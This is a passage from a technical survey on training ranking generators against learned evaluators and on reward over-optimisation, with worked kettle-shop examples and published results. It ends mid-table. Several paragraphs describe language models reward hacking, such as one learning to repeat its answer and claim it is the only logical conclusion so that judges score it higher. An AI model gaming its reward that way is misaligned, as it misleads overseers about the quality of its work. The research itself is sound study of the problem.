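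The subtraction also relies on scores for lists that the platform never shows. Feng and colleagues cut the log of a public advertising dataset into lists of ten, so every reward depends on a nine-item list unlike any in the training data. The subtraction can also fail to reward substitutes. If a page has two identical kettles and the shopper will buy at most one, removing either leaves expected sales unchanged, so both get zero reward. To learn that one kettle is worth including, the generator needs other samples that contain just one.

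On data from the Taobao app, the full reward produced lists with an average evaluator score of 0.203 for the top five items. The average was 0.195 without the differential reward and 0.099 without the self reward. These scores come from the same evaluator used to train the generator, so they measure how well each reward helps training raise the score, but they are weak evidence of whether users would prefer the lists. The live test is better evidence, and in it the number of items users clicked rose by 6.1%.

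### Sending gradients through a sort

Policy gradients require only the evaluator's score. RewardRank, by Bhatt and colleagues, also uses how that score would respond to a small change in the evaluator's input, which can be calculated because the evaluator is a neural network. If this information could be passed back to the generator, a single evaluation could improve every item's position, with no random sampling of lists.

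Sorting keeps the evaluator's score from providing a useful gradient for training the generator. RewardRank's generator processes all the candidates together, assigns each a number, and sorts by those numbers. A slight change in one number usually leaves the order unchanged, so the evaluator's score stays the same. When a change is large enough to swap two items, the score jumps.

SoftSort, an existing method that RewardRank adopts, replaces the sorted list with a blurred version of it. Let *s*ᵢ be the number assigned to item *i* and *s*₍ₖ₎ the *k*-th highest number. The weight of item *i* in position *k* is

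P(*k*, *i*) = exp(−|*s*ᵢ − *s*₍ₖ₎| / *T*) / Σ exp(−|*s*ⱼ − *s*₍ₖ₎| / *T*),

where the sum runs over all items *j* and the temperature *T* controls the blur. If the kettle, toaster and mug have the numbers 2.0, 1.5 and 0.2, a temperature of 0.5 gives these weights:

| | Kettle | Toaster | Mug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position 1 | 72% | 26% | 2% |
| Position 2 | 26% | 69% | 5% |
| Position 3 | 2% | 7% | 91% |

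RewardRank represents each item as a vector and fills each position with the weighted average of the items' vectors. The evaluator scores this list of blends, and training maximises the average score. Raising the toaster's number slightly now changes all three blends slightly, so the score has a slope that training can follow. As the temperature falls towards zero, the blends approach the real items in sorted order. At a temperature of 0.1, the kettle has 99% of the weight in the first position.

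The evaluator was trained on real items, so its score for a blend, such as 72% kettle and 26% toaster, is an extrapolation. Errors in these scores can misdirect the generator's training even if the evaluator is perfect on every real list. For example, a blend might score well by combining the low price of one product with the popularity of another, but the user would get the sorted list of real products, which might score much lower.

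Setting a low temperature does not remove this risk, because training can still sharpen or blur the blends by scaling the generator's numbers. Multiplying them all by ten, for example, has the same effect as dividing the temperature by ten. Training will tend towards whichever the evaluator scores higher.

Bhatt and colleagues hypothesise that a generator trained on blended lists will also produce good real ones, and their results support this in the settings they tried. With their correction for unreliable scores switched off, they varied the temperature from 0.1 to 1.0 and tested the real sorted lists in two simulations. In the first, based on a model of clicks in the Chinese search engine Baidu, the chance of at least one click stayed between 53.0% and 53.3%. In the second, a large language model played a shopper who disliked repeated brands and colours, and the purchase rate stayed between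 54.8% and 55.1%. If blending had done serious damage, the lists should have performed noticeably worse at higher temperatures. A more direct check would compare the evaluator's score for each blended list with its score for the real list that replaces it.

The same experiments included a policy gradient trained on the same type of reward model. In the Baidu simulation, its rankings had a 48.1% chance of getting at least one click with one sampled list per update, and 50.1% with ten. RewardRank reached 53.6% with its correction switched on, and trained in about 7 hours, compared with 16 for the ten-sample policy gradient. The policy gradient did worse than standard methods that learned from clicks on individual items and used no list-level reward, which reached about 52%. This may be due more to the implementation than to policy gradients in general, since well-tuned versions did much better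 in the 2026 comparison below. The Baidu simulation also can't show whether a method learned how items interact. Its click probabilities depend only on position and each item's own relevance, so sorting by relevance is always optimal.

### Matching a group of scored lists

Instead of trying to raise one list's score, a training procedure can score several lists for the same request, turn the scores into target probabilities, and train the generator to match them. *GoalRank* does this with a group that contains the generator's current list and lists from a set of auxiliary policies, some of them simple rules and others small neural networks. For a group with average score *m* and standard deviation σ, the target probability of list *x* is

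π_ref(*x*) = exp((*r*(*x*) − *m*) / σ) / Σ exp((*r*(*x*′) − *m*) / σ),

and the loss is

L = −Σ π_ref(*x*) log π(*x* | *c*),

with both sums running over the group. Because log π(*x* | *c*) is a sum over positions, every choice in a list gets the same weight, namely the list's target probability. The generator learns about individual choices only from differences between lists. If the high-scoring lists all begin with the kettle, their weights add up in the kettle's favour.

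After its supervised pre-training, Yan and Li's ReAlign also trains its generator to match a distribution over a group of scored lists.

The three kettle pages from the first section, Lists A, B and C, had scores of 10, 12 and 15, but List C's true value was only 6. If the three form a group, the targets are 6.6%, 17.6% and 75.8%, so training would push hardest towards List C, the worst page.

GoalRank justifies learning from an imperfect reward model by arguing that large score gaps probably reflect real differences, since moderate errors should not reverse the order of lists whose scores are far enough apart. But these gaps are between estimated scores, so overrating a list can itself widen the gap. List C scores 5 points above List A, although its true value is 4 points lower. The formula also ignores the absolute size of the gaps. Scores of 10.0, 10.2 and 10.5 produce the same targets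 as 10, 12 and 15, so a group of nearly equal lists affects training as strongly as a group with clear winners. GoalRank relies on its auxiliary policies to supply lists that differ enough.

Group size considerably affects GoalRank's performance. On data from Kuaishou, its hit rate, measured against each user's last six interactions, was 62.9% with three lists per group, about 70% with eight to twenty, and 63.5% with a hundred. According to the paper, very large groups shrink the gaps between lists, which amplifies the reward model's bias.

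A separate experiment tested the effect of errors by mixing random noise into the scores. With equal weights on the score and the noise, the hit rate fell from 69.9% to 63.8%, still above the best competing method at 55.8%. The test does not establish the paper's conclusion that GoalRank is robust to bias in the reward model, because random noise favours no particular kind of list and so mostly averages out over many groups. An evaluator that consistently overrates pages full of expensive kettles would keep pushing the generator towards such pages.

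### The case for one large generator

GoalRank's theorem compares two families of policies. The first consists of weighted averages, Σ ωᵢ πᵢ, of *k* small generators, each with a limited width and depth. The evaluator appears only as the weights ωᵢ, which add up to 1. The second family consists of single generators at least as wide as the *k* small ones put together, plus *n* extra units. The error of a family is the smallest KL divergence KL(π\* ‖ π) that any of its members can achieve. Here π\* is an ideal policy that gives each list a probability proportional to exp(*r*\*(*x*)/τ), where *r*\* is a reward without errors and τ controls how strongly π\* favours the best lists. According to the theorem, a large enough single generator has a strictly smaller error, which approaches zero as *n* grows.

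The proof first counts the possible lists. Choosing and ordering 6 items from 50 gives about 11.4 billion lists, and a policy needs a probability for each. Twenty small generators with a million parameters each have only 20 million parameters in total, so their combinations can represent only a small fraction of the possible policies. For almost every target policy, their error cannot fall below some fixed amount. A wide network can contain copies of all the small generators and use its extra units to compute their weights, so it can do at least as well as they do. With enough additional width, it can approximate any policy over a finite set of lists as closely as required, so its error eventually falls below that fixed amount.

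The weakest assumption is that an evaluator acts like a set of weights, when a real evaluator compares finished lists. Suppose two generators each pick one of six orders at random. Whatever the weights, the combined policy shows the best order 17% of the time, while an evaluator that keeps the better of the two proposals shows it 31% of the time. The formula therefore leaves out much of the benefit of selection when generators propose lists at random. The main conclusion still holds, because a wide enough network could imitate this selection too, but that network might need to be far larger than the theorem's comparison suggests. The proof also assumes that the ideal policy gives every list some probability. A system that always shows one fixed list per request has infinite error under this KL divergence, even if that list is the best one.

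The most important fact for over-optimisation is that GoalRank trains on an estimate of the reward, because nobody has the error-free reward *r*\*. If the estimate overrates a list by *b*, the target multiplies that list's odds against an accurately scored one by e^(*b*/τ). The theorem also applies to this faulty target, so a larger generator can match it more closely. The extra capacity does not make the evaluator's scores match users' preferences any better. A large generator can learn to produce List C whenever the evaluator scores it highest, even if a small one might have been unable to do so reliably.

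Removing the evaluator from the serving system also makes corrections slower. *GoalRank* acknowledges that a generator used alone adapts less easily when business goals change. The same is true when engineers discover that the evaluator overrates some lists. A system that selects among proposals improves as soon as they replace the evaluator, but a trained generator has to be retrained.

In practice the reward model was good enough to produce a modest gain. On a short-video platform with more than half a billion daily users, GoalRank picked 6 videos from 120 candidates in a test of at least two weeks. It raised time in the app by 0.149% and watch time by 0.197% compared with a production system that had tens of generators. The company then gave all its users a combination of GoalRank and the old system. That combination had raised time in the app by 0.092%.

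### A target for every position

Qiu and colleagues compare alternative items at the same point in the same page, in a method they call whole-page policy improvement. Training proceeds in rounds, and each round has four steps:

1. The current generator builds one page for each request. Training saves the partial page before every choice.
2. At each partial page, the procedure picks a few candidates to test. On the public datasets these are the six that the generator favours most and two random others.
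3. The generator places each of these candidates next and completes the page at random. The evaluator scores the complete page, and this score becomes the candidate's estimated value, *Q*.
4. The procedure shifts probability towards candidates with a high *Q*, then trains the generator to match the new probabilities. Candidates that it did not test keep the probabilities they had.

In the first example, a page that starts with the kettle scores 1.0 if the toaster comes next and 1.4 if the mug does. Both pages start the same way, so the difference is attributed to the second choice. GRN also compares pages with and without an item, but it keeps all the other items unchanged. Here the generator generates the rest of the page again for each candidate, so a candidate also gets credit for the good continuations it allows.

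If *p*ᵢ is the generator's current probability for candidate *i*, the target is

*q*ᵢ = *p*ᵢ exp(*Q*ᵢ/τ) / Σ *p*ⱼ exp(*Q*ⱼ/τ).

These targets exactly maximise the average *Q* minus τ times the KL divergence from the current probabilities. The generator then learns them by minimising the cross-entropy loss −Σ *q*ᵢ log π(*i* | *s*), summed over the partial pages *s*.

The temperature τ determines how strongly a difference in scores changes the probabilities. The table shows the rule applied to three candidates, first with the correct values and then with the third candidate overrated by 1.0.

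| Candidate | Current probability | Correct *Q* | Target, τ = 0.5 | Target, τ = 0.1 | *Q* with error | Target with error, τ = 0.5 | Target with error, τ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.60 | 1.0 | 0.40 | 0.01 | 1.0 | 0.31 | 0.00 |
| Second | 0.30 | 1.5 | 0.55 | 0.99 | 1.5 | 0.43 | 0.13 |
| Third | 0.10 | 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 1.8 | 0.26 | 0.87 |

The temperature τ controls both how fast the generator learns from the evaluator and how much an evaluator error affects it. At the lower temperature, the generator finds the best candidate almost at once if the scores are correct, but with the error it gives the worst candidate 87% of the probability, compared with 26% at the higher temperature. An error of *b* multiplies a candidate's odds by e^(*b*/τ). For *b* = 1, this factor is about 7 at a temperature of 0.5 and about 22,000 at 0.1.

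Qiu and colleagues set τ to 0.01 on data from a large content feed, after dividing all scores by the average score of a logged page. With this τ, if one candidate's completed page scores higher than another's by 1% of the average, its odds are multiplied by 2.7. If the evaluator overrates a page by 5% of the average, the factor is 148. They chose τ on validation data using the same evaluator that supplied the training reward, so they could not account for the evaluator's errors in choosing it.

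A high temperature protects the generator only for a while, because the penalty in each round measures distance from the current generator, not the original one. If the values of *Q* stay the same, five rounds at a temperature of 0.5 give the same result as one round at 0.1. Qiu and colleagues prove that, with exact values of *Q*, no round can lower the expected score, and that repeated rounds over all the candidates converge on the page with the highest score. This holds at any positive temperature, as long as the starting generator gives every page some chance. But this is the evaluator's score, so in the shop with the overrated kettle page, the theorem guarantees that the generator ends up at List C.

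The practical algorithm completes the page only once per candidate, so its estimates of *Q* are noisy. Each estimate is correct on average, but the exponential in the target rule gives more weight to completions that happen to score high than to those that happen to score low. Suppose a candidate with a 10% probability leads to pages that score 0.5 or 1.5 with equal chance, while every alternative leads to a score of 1.0. The average scores are equal, so the candidate's probability should stay at 10%. Instead, its average target is 13.6% at a temperature of 0.5 and 47% at 0.1. Low temperatures therefore amplify sampling noise as well as evaluator errors, although later rounds draw new completions and can correct some of the effect of that noise.

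### How the methods compare

Qiu and colleagues trained several methods with the same small generator network and the same evaluator, including PPO with a learned baseline and GRPO, a policy-gradient method that samples eight pages per request and compares each page's score with the group's average. The quality figures are percentage improvements over the logged pages, as measured by a referee, a separately trained model that none of the methods used in training. The figures for KuaiRand and for RL4RS, a public dataset of purchase logs, are averages over three page lengths.

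| Method | KuaiRand | RL4RS | Content feed | Evaluator calls in training, content feed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoalRank | 24.73% | 3.73% | 12.30% | 127.5 million |
| DeGRe | 26.69% | 3.59% | 12.75% | 697.8 million |
| PPO | 32.75% | 4.67% | 10.44% | 3.1 million |
| GRPO | 32.74% | 6.43% | 12.68% | 14.2 million |
| Whole-page policy improvement | 34.35% | 7.09% | 13.92% | 396.1 million |

Whole-page policy improvement performed best on all three datasets and on a synthetic benchmark with known true scores. Its advantage over the best policy-gradient method was consistent but fairly small, at 1.6 percentage points on KuaiRand and 0.66 on RL4RS. It also used far more evaluator calls, about 28 times as many as GRPO on the content feed, so part of the advantage may come from scoring more pages. But more scoring alone is not enough, because DeGRe used even more calls on the content feed and did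 worse.

The PPO in this comparison used a learned network to estimate its baseline. Huzhang and colleagues had found that sampled completions work better, so a version of EG-Rerank might have narrowed the gap. The comparison is also a poor test of GoalRank's main claim, because every generator had about 250,000 parameters and GoalRank's gains were largest in models with 10 million to 100 million.

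GoalRank and DeGRe fell further behind whole-page policy improvement on longer pages. On the shortest KuaiRand pages, GoalRank improved on the log by 23.67%, while whole-page policy improvement improved on it by 27.59%. On the longest pages, the gains were 25.02% and 40.96%, respectively. Qiu and colleagues point out that methods such as DeGRe train towards targets that stay fixed as the generator improves. In a separate experiment, they built all the targets with the untrained starting generator, and the resulting pages were worse. Quality also fell clearly when they scored each candidate by its own predicted response instead of by the complete page.

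The methods also differ in how much uncertainty remains in the generator after training. Qiu and colleagues measured this with next-item entropy, scaled from 0 for certainty to 1 for equal probabilities across all permitted items. Their generator finished at 0.67 and 0.72 on the public datasets and 0.51 on the content feed. GRPO finished at 0.06 or below, despite a bonus for keeping its entropy high. With ten candidates, 0.06 corresponds to a probability of about 98% for one item. A generator this certain rarely tries other items, so it is unlikely to discover a better page, or to recover if engineers correct the evaluator and continue training.

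Higher entropy does not make the pages more varied for users, because the trained generator always shows its most probable item at each position. The entropy also depends partly on when training stopped. If a single page has the highest score, the convergence theorem implies that exact updates would eventually put almost all the probability on it.

The trained generator's lead over beam search, the serving-time search described in the first section, was widest on the longest KuaiRand pages. The generator improved on the log by 40.96% there, compared with 31.73% for a beam search that kept 32 partial pages. The search needed about 62,000 evaluator calls and 163 milliseconds per page, while the generator needed no calls and 0.16 milliseconds. Training the generator takes many evaluator calls, but a busy platform would soon save as many by not running the search. On the content feed, training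 used 396 million calls, which a search of the same width would use on only about 114,000 pages.

This result may not hold for every kind of search. The beam search ranked partial pages by the items already placed, without estimating what could follow, whereas the generator had learned from complete pages. A search that completed each partial page before scoring it would be a fairer comparison, although it would need even more evaluator calls per request.

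## Why optimising the score makes it less reliable

Every training method in the previous section moves the generator towards lists with high scores. A list can score highly because users would like it or because the evaluator overrates it, and training rewards both equally. The evaluator's average error on the generator's lists therefore tends to grow during training, even though the evaluator does not change.

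A list can score highly without providing a real benefit for three reasons. Random error gives some ordinary lists high scores by chance. Systematic error makes the evaluator overrate whole kinds of list, often ones that the logs hardly cover. A wrong target, such as clicks, makes the score misleading even when every prediction is accurate. More logs of the same kind reduce random error but may not remove systematic error, and they cannot correct the target.

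### Choosing the luckiest list

Suppose an evaluator scores several lists for one request, and each list would truly lead to 0.30 purchases on average. The evaluator's errors are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.05. The highest score still tends to be too high, and the overestimate grows with the number of lists scored. The highest of 10 scores averages 0.377, the highest of 100 averages 0.425, and the highest of 1,000 averages 0.462, while the list chosen for its high score would still lead to only 0.30 purchases on average.

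Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, gave this effect its name. The textbook-length survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also calls it maximisation bias. It does not depend on normal errors or equal true values, as Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, shows with a short proof. Let *a* be the list with the highest score and *b* the list with the highest true value. List *a* scores at least as high as *b*, and its true value is no higher than that of *b*, so

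*r*(*a*) − *v*(*a*) ≥ *r*(*b*) − *v*(*b*).

The right-hand side averages zero because *b* is the same list whatever the errors are. The average overestimate for the chosen list therefore cannot be negative.

Only errors that differ between the competing lists cause the problem. If the evaluator overestimates how ready a customer is to buy, all the scores for that request rise together and the choice stays the same. Ben-Haim reproduces an example with two equally good options, each equally likely to be overestimated or underestimated by the same amount. The higher estimate is too high 75% of the time if the errors are independent, but only 50% of the time if they always match, in which case the overestimate averages zero. A thousand nearly identical lists probably share much of their error, so they should inflate the top score less than a thousand unrelated ones.

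If the true values also vary, with a standard deviation of 0.02 around a mean of 0.30, the scores have a standard deviation of √(0.02² + 0.05²) = 0.054. The table shows the average gain in purchases from choosing the highest-scoring list instead of a random one.

| Lists to choose from | Predicted gain | Actual gain | Gain with a perfect evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.083 | 0.011 | 0.031 |
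| 100 | 0.135 | 0.019 | 0.050 |
| 1,000 | 0.175 | 0.024 | 0.065 |

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, prove the rule behind these figures. If the true value *X* and the error *Z* are independent and normal, and the error averages zero, the lists with score *s* have an average true value of

E[*X*] + (*s* − E[*X*]) × Var(*X*) / (Var(*X*) + Var(*Z*)).

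Here the fraction is 0.0004 / 0.0029, so only 14% of any predicted gain is real. Because the fraction is always positive, a higher score still means a higher true value on average. Errors of this kind can waste most of the optimisation, but they cannot make the result worse than a random choice. Choosing the highest score is therefore still sensible, even though the score is a bad forecast. *Valuing Winners* (2026) makes the same distinction for A/B tests, where the highest estimate overstates the winner's benefit but is still a good way to choose a version.

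If independent normal error were the only problem, the real fraction would also stay constant as optimisation became stronger. In the AliExpress simulation, it was about 82% for the step from conventional ranking to standard PPO but only about two-thirds for the further step to EG-Rerank. This is only weak evidence of some other kind of error, because there were just three methods and the differences between them were small.

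Random error in the evaluator's scores can lower the true value of the chosen list if the error is larger for worse lists. Suppose 50 familiar lists are each worth 0.30 and have errors with a standard deviation of 0.01. Another 50 unfamiliar lists are each worth 0.25, with a standard deviation of 0.05. The evaluator overrates neither group on average, but the best score among the unfamiliar lists averages 0.36, against 0.32 for the familiar ones, and an unfamiliar list has the highest score overall more than 95% of the time. Choosing by score therefore gives an average true value of about 0.25, compared with 0.275 for choosing at random.

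A single score doesn't show whether a prediction is well supported or a guess. In *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model*, Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2025) blame this for reward hacking in language models. When they trained a language model on a standard reward model, its win rate peaked at around step 600 and then fell.

### Lists that the logs do not cover

Errors on unfamiliar lists can also be systematic, in which case training the evaluator on more logs of the same kind does not remove them. In the 30-item ordering task from the second section, the model's errors were larger on orders unlike its biased training sample. Huzhang and colleagues show this in a chart of sorted errors but give no averages, so the size of the difference is unclear. They also did not train a generator against this model, which would have favoured the orders that the model overrated.

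Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, show how badly an accurate model can mislead an optimiser. In terms of the kettle shop, let *t* be the share of a page given to expensive kettles. Sales rise in a straight line until *t* reaches 0.99, then drop to zero at *t* = 1. An analyst with unlimited data, spread evenly over all values of *t*, fits a straight line through the origin. The line's typical error is under 6% of the highest possible sales. But the line keeps rising, so the optimiser chooses *t* = 1, a page of only expensive kettles. The model predicts 99.5% of the highest possible sales for that page, but actual sales are zero.

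A second model trained on separate data would not reveal the mistake, because it would produce the same line. Bastani and colleagues accept that such a sudden drop is unlikely in practice, but they argue that real problems have many more inputs than this one, which gives a model many more places to be wrong.

A flexible neural network could fit the drop, but it would bring a different bias. Designers use regularisation to stop flexible models from memorising noise, and this pulls predictions towards a default value where data is scarce. Poor lists are often scarce because the old system rarely showed them, so pulling their scores towards the average overrates them. List C, the page of nine expensive kettles from the first section, has a true value of 6. If the evaluator had no relevant data and gave it a typical score of 10, it would overrate the page by 4.

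Bastani and colleagues also tested the problem in a realistic simulation of assigning refugees to cities, in which no policy could raise employment above what random assignment achieves. The usual method, which judges a policy by a model's predictions, still estimated gains of around 60%, and the figure remained stable when they resampled the data. The experiment shows that the method can estimate a large gain where none exists, but not that real matching programmes fail. One research team has since confirmed gains with a method that does not rely on a model's predictions.

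An inequality connects coverage to the size of the error. Let μ be the distribution of lists used to test the evaluator and π the distribution that the generator produces. Then

|E_π[*r* − *v*]| ≤ √(E_μ[(π/μ)²]) × √(E_μ[(*r* − *v*)²]).

The second factor is the evaluator's typical error on the test lists. The first factor is 1 when the generator's lists have the same distribution as the test lists, and it grows as the generator concentrates on lists that were rare in the test. In the kettle example, the starting generator produced List C for 1% of requests. The evaluator overrated that page by 9 purchases per 100 showings, so its average overestimate was 0.09. After training with the weak KL penalty, List C's share was 93% and the average overestimate was 8.4. The first factor had grown to 9.3, while the second stayed at 0.9. If the test lists came from logs that never contained List C, the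 first factor would be infinite, and accuracy on the test would not limit the average overestimate.

Covariance explains when the true value starts to fall. As *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) sets out, the exponential rule from the previous section, applied to whole lists as π₀(*x*) exp(*r*(*x*)/τ), gives the highest average score for a given KL divergence. Lowering the temperature τ allows a larger divergence, and the average true value then changes at the rate

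dE[*v*] / d(1/τ) = Cov(*r*, *v*),

where the covariance is over the lists that the policy currently produces. More optimisation helps while the higher-scoring lists among these are also the better ones. With independent normal errors, the covariance always equals the variance of the true values, so it stays positive. With the three kettle pages it starts positive, because List B is better than List A and scores higher. It turns negative once List C has about 5% of the probability. The average true value peaks there at 10.7, when the average score is only 11.2 and can still rise to 15.

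A team could use covariance to predict this turning point before training. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) uses a covariance identity to compare reward models by the true gain each would produce, without any training. The calculation needs true values for a sample of outputs, in this case lists, and a platform could get those values only by showing the lists to users.

Averaging several evaluators reduces random error but not an error that they share. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) trained a language model to solve school mathematics problems. The reward was another model's estimate of the probability that an answer was correct, or in some runs the trained model's own estimate. Accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, but in longer runs it collapsed while the reward kept rising. The model had learned to repeat its answer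 and to state that it was the only logical conclusion. Averaging the judgements of four different models made the reward smoother, but accuracy still collapsed. The same empty phrases raised most of the judges' estimates, so random error alone would not explain the collapse.

### The rise and fall in language models

Gao and colleagues measured how the true value changes as optimisation increases. Collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, in place of human judges. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, which they used to train and validate smaller reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against each smaller model and checked the results with the gold model.

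They compared reinforcement learning with best-of-*n*, which samples *n* answers and keeps the one that the small model scores highest. With *d* as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gain in gold score followed

R = *d*(α − β*d*) for best-of-*n*, and

R = *d*(α − β log *d*) for reinforcement learning.

The constants α and β differ between the two methods and depend on the reward model. Roughly, α describes how fast the gold score rises early on, and β describes how strongly further optimisation counteracts that rise. The best-of-*n* curve peaks at *d* = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence at the peak. The reinforcement-learning curve falls more slowly, returning to zero at about 7.4 times the KL divergence at its peak.

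Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula using results up to *n* = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to *n* = 60,000. The reinforcement-learning formula is less secure because it gives an impossible infinite slope at the start of training. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that this formula also fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model, but a quadratic curve in *d* fitted about as well. The evidence for a rise followed by a fall is therefore stronger than the evidence for the exact curve.

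The pattern holds on average, but individual cases can be erratic. One test question was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Out of 10 answers, the one the small model scored highest was a sponge, with a gold score of 0.48. Out of 100, it was a tornado, which raised the small model's score from 0.23 to 0.90 but lowered the gold score to −0.34. Out of 30,000, it was a pothole, and the gold score rose to 0.55.

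Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike the training data. For example, if longer answers are better throughout the training data, a reward model may keep favouring longer answers even when the extra length no longer helps. They did not experimentally separate this cause from others. Larger reward models made the fall less steep, and more training data generally improved the results, although models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance.

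The size of the policy mattered less. A language model with 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL divergence as one with 1.2 billion, and the gap between the two scores was nearly the same for both models. This is some evidence against the concern that a large generator will exploit an evaluator more than a small generator would. But it comes from only two sizes of language model, both thousands of times larger than the generators that Qiu and colleagues compared.

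### How far a page can move

KL divergence calculated with natural logarithms is measured in nats. If a starting generator makes all 10! orders of ten items equally likely, a trained generator that always shows one of them has a KL divergence of log(10!), or about 15.1 nats, which is the maximum from that start. If the generator also chooses the ten items from a hundred, the maximum is about 45.6 nats. A pre-trained generator already favours some lists, so it may need to move much less. For example, going from a 1% chance of showing List C to always showing it takes 4.6 nats.

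For best-of-*n*, the divergence is

log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*,

assuming that no two samples tie. This gives 3.6 nats for the best of 100 and 5.2 for the best of 500, the search that did about as well as the final AliExpress generator in simulation. The AliExpress generator itself may have moved much further than 5.2 nats. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence than best-of-*n* for the same improvement. A policy can also change in ways that affect neither the score nor the true value, such as always putting one of two equally good items first. KL divergence is therefore useful for comparing runs of the same method, but not for comparing different methods.

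The divergence also limits how much real improvement is possible. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, assume that true values are independent and normally distributed, with standard deviation σ. If a policy has moved at most *K* nats and its reward model learned from *M* comparisons between pairs of outputs, the true gain is at most

σ √(2 min(*K*, log(1 + 2*pM*))),

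where *p* is the share of all possible outputs that are suitable for a given request.

With 5.2 nats and plenty of data, the limit is 3.2σ. Choosing the best of 500 with a perfect evaluator would gain 3.0σ, so best-of-*n* comes close to the limit. At 15.1 nats the limit is 5.5σ, or 0.11 purchases with the σ of 0.02 from the earlier example. If the assumptions held, a predicted gain well above this would have to be partly error.

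The limit from data rises very slowly. If every output suits every request, increasing the data from 1,000 comparisons to a million raises that limit by only 38%. This is probably too pessimistic for ranking, because the proof assumes that comparisons reveal nothing about outputs they do not include, whereas a list evaluator can learn about a new list from others that share its items. In the theory, optimising beyond what the data supports is also useless but harmless, because the reward model that Aouad and colleagues analyse gives the exact expected value of each output, which real evaluators are not guaranteed to do.

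Aouad and colleagues tested the data limit with language models, using 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each amount of data, they found the *n* that gave the highest true gain. With their smallest reward model, the square root of log *M* explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak gain and log *M* itself explained 99.0%, so the experiment supports slow growth more clearly than it supports the exact formula. They used the true scores to find each peak, which a platform could not do from its logs.

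### Rare but enormous errors

A small KL divergence limits the damage only if extreme errors in the reward are rare enough. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves this by considering heavy-tailed errors, for which the chance of an extreme value shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve. With such errors, a policy can reach any average score while its KL divergence from the starting policy stays arbitrarily close to zero, and its true value may be no higher than at the start.

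Suppose a video platform's evaluator overrates one list in 10,000 by at least 100 minutes of watch time, and one in 100 million by at least 10,000 minutes. If the generator shows lists of the first kind for 1% of requests, its average score rises by at least about a minute, at a KL divergence of 0.036 nats. If it shows lists of the second kind for 0.01% of requests, the score rises at least as much at a KL divergence of only 0.0008 nats, so the rarer, larger errors take less divergence to exploit. In both cases, almost all users would see the same lists as before, so actual watch time would hardly change.

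Many list evaluators could not overestimate by 10,000 minutes because their scores have an upper limit. RewardRank's probability cannot exceed 1, and the AliExpress score for a page of 15 items cannot exceed 15. The theorem does not strictly apply to such scores. SurvEval estimates an outcome as e^*f*, which has no upper limit. If the errors in *f* are normal, they multiply the estimate by a log-normal factor, which is heavy-tailed. If those errors have a standard deviation of 1, about one item in a thousand would get an estimate at least 22 times too high.

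Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy-tailed error in two reward models for language and found mostly light tails, although one test was ambiguous. They also prove that if the error is light-tailed and independent of the true value, and the true value has no upper limit, then reducing the KL penalty raises the true value without limit. This doesn't explain the decline that Gao and colleagues measured, which Kwa and colleagues think probably happens because error and true value are not independent. Errors can average zero and still depend on the true value, as the example with 50 familiar and 50 unfamiliar lists showed. List C shows the same dependence in a systematic error, since its overestimate of 9 purchases is finite but falls on the worst of the three pages.

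Bounding a list evaluator's score therefore removes the most extreme danger but not the more ordinary one. A KL penalty can still keep the generator from producing a page like List C, but it also discourages List B.

### Accurate predictions of the wrong outcome

Gao and colleagues treat the gold model's judgement as the truth, so their experiments exclude one cause of failure, which is that human labels can differ from what people want. They list this as their main limitation. In ranking, the equivalent problem is that the recorded outcome can differ from what users value.

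The misleading thumbnails from the second section show how large this gap can become. Suppose a page shows ten videos. An honest thumbnail averages 0.10 clicks and 0.08 satisfied users, while a misleading one averages 0.15 clicks and 0.02 satisfied users. An evaluator that predicts clicks perfectly gives a page of honest thumbnails a score of 1.0 and a page of misleading ones 1.5. When the generator replaces all the honest thumbnails with misleading ones, clicks rise by half, but satisfied users fall from 0.8 to 0.2 per page.

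The conflict between clicks and satisfaction may be hard to see in the logs. If the old system rarely showed misleading thumbnails, most of the variation in clicks came from how well the videos suited the user, so clicks and satisfaction rose and fell together. The conflict appears when the generator starts filling a limited number of places with whatever gets the most clicks.

Because the predictions are right, comparing the scores with new clicks would reveal no error. Even an A/B test would favour the misleading page if it counted only clicks. To detect the harm, the company would have to measure something other than clicks, such as whether users finish the videos they open.

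## How exploitation shows itself in ranking and recommendation

Few studies measure how far a generator exploits a list-level score, because doing so requires the true values of lists that no platform has shown to users. The clearest exception is the AliExpress simulation, where a known rule determines the true values. Most other published cases concern item-level rewards, which score one item for one user and ignore the rest of the page. Some of these cases show worse exploitation than the simulation does, but they provide no evidence of how a generator exploits errors in scoring combinations of items.

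### A list-level score that outruns the true value

In the simulation, Huzhang and colleagues gave each item 30 random features. A neural network with random weights set each item's base purchase rate, and a second score measured how well the item added variety to the items above it. The chance of a purchase was a weighted average of the two, with more weight on variety further down the list. They ran the experiment ten times with fresh data.

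The table gives the average results for six methods, in purchases per list. The last column is the evaluator's score minus the true value.

| Method | Use of the evaluator | Evaluator score | True value | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ListNet | None; learns from logged purchases | 5.626 | 5.578 | 0.05 |
| Greedy selection | Picks the best-scoring item for each position in turn | 5.775 | 5.739 | 0.04 |
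| Deep Q-network | Training reward | 6.188 | 6.194 | −0.01 |
| Monte Carlo control | Training reward | 6.366 | 6.300 | 0.07 |
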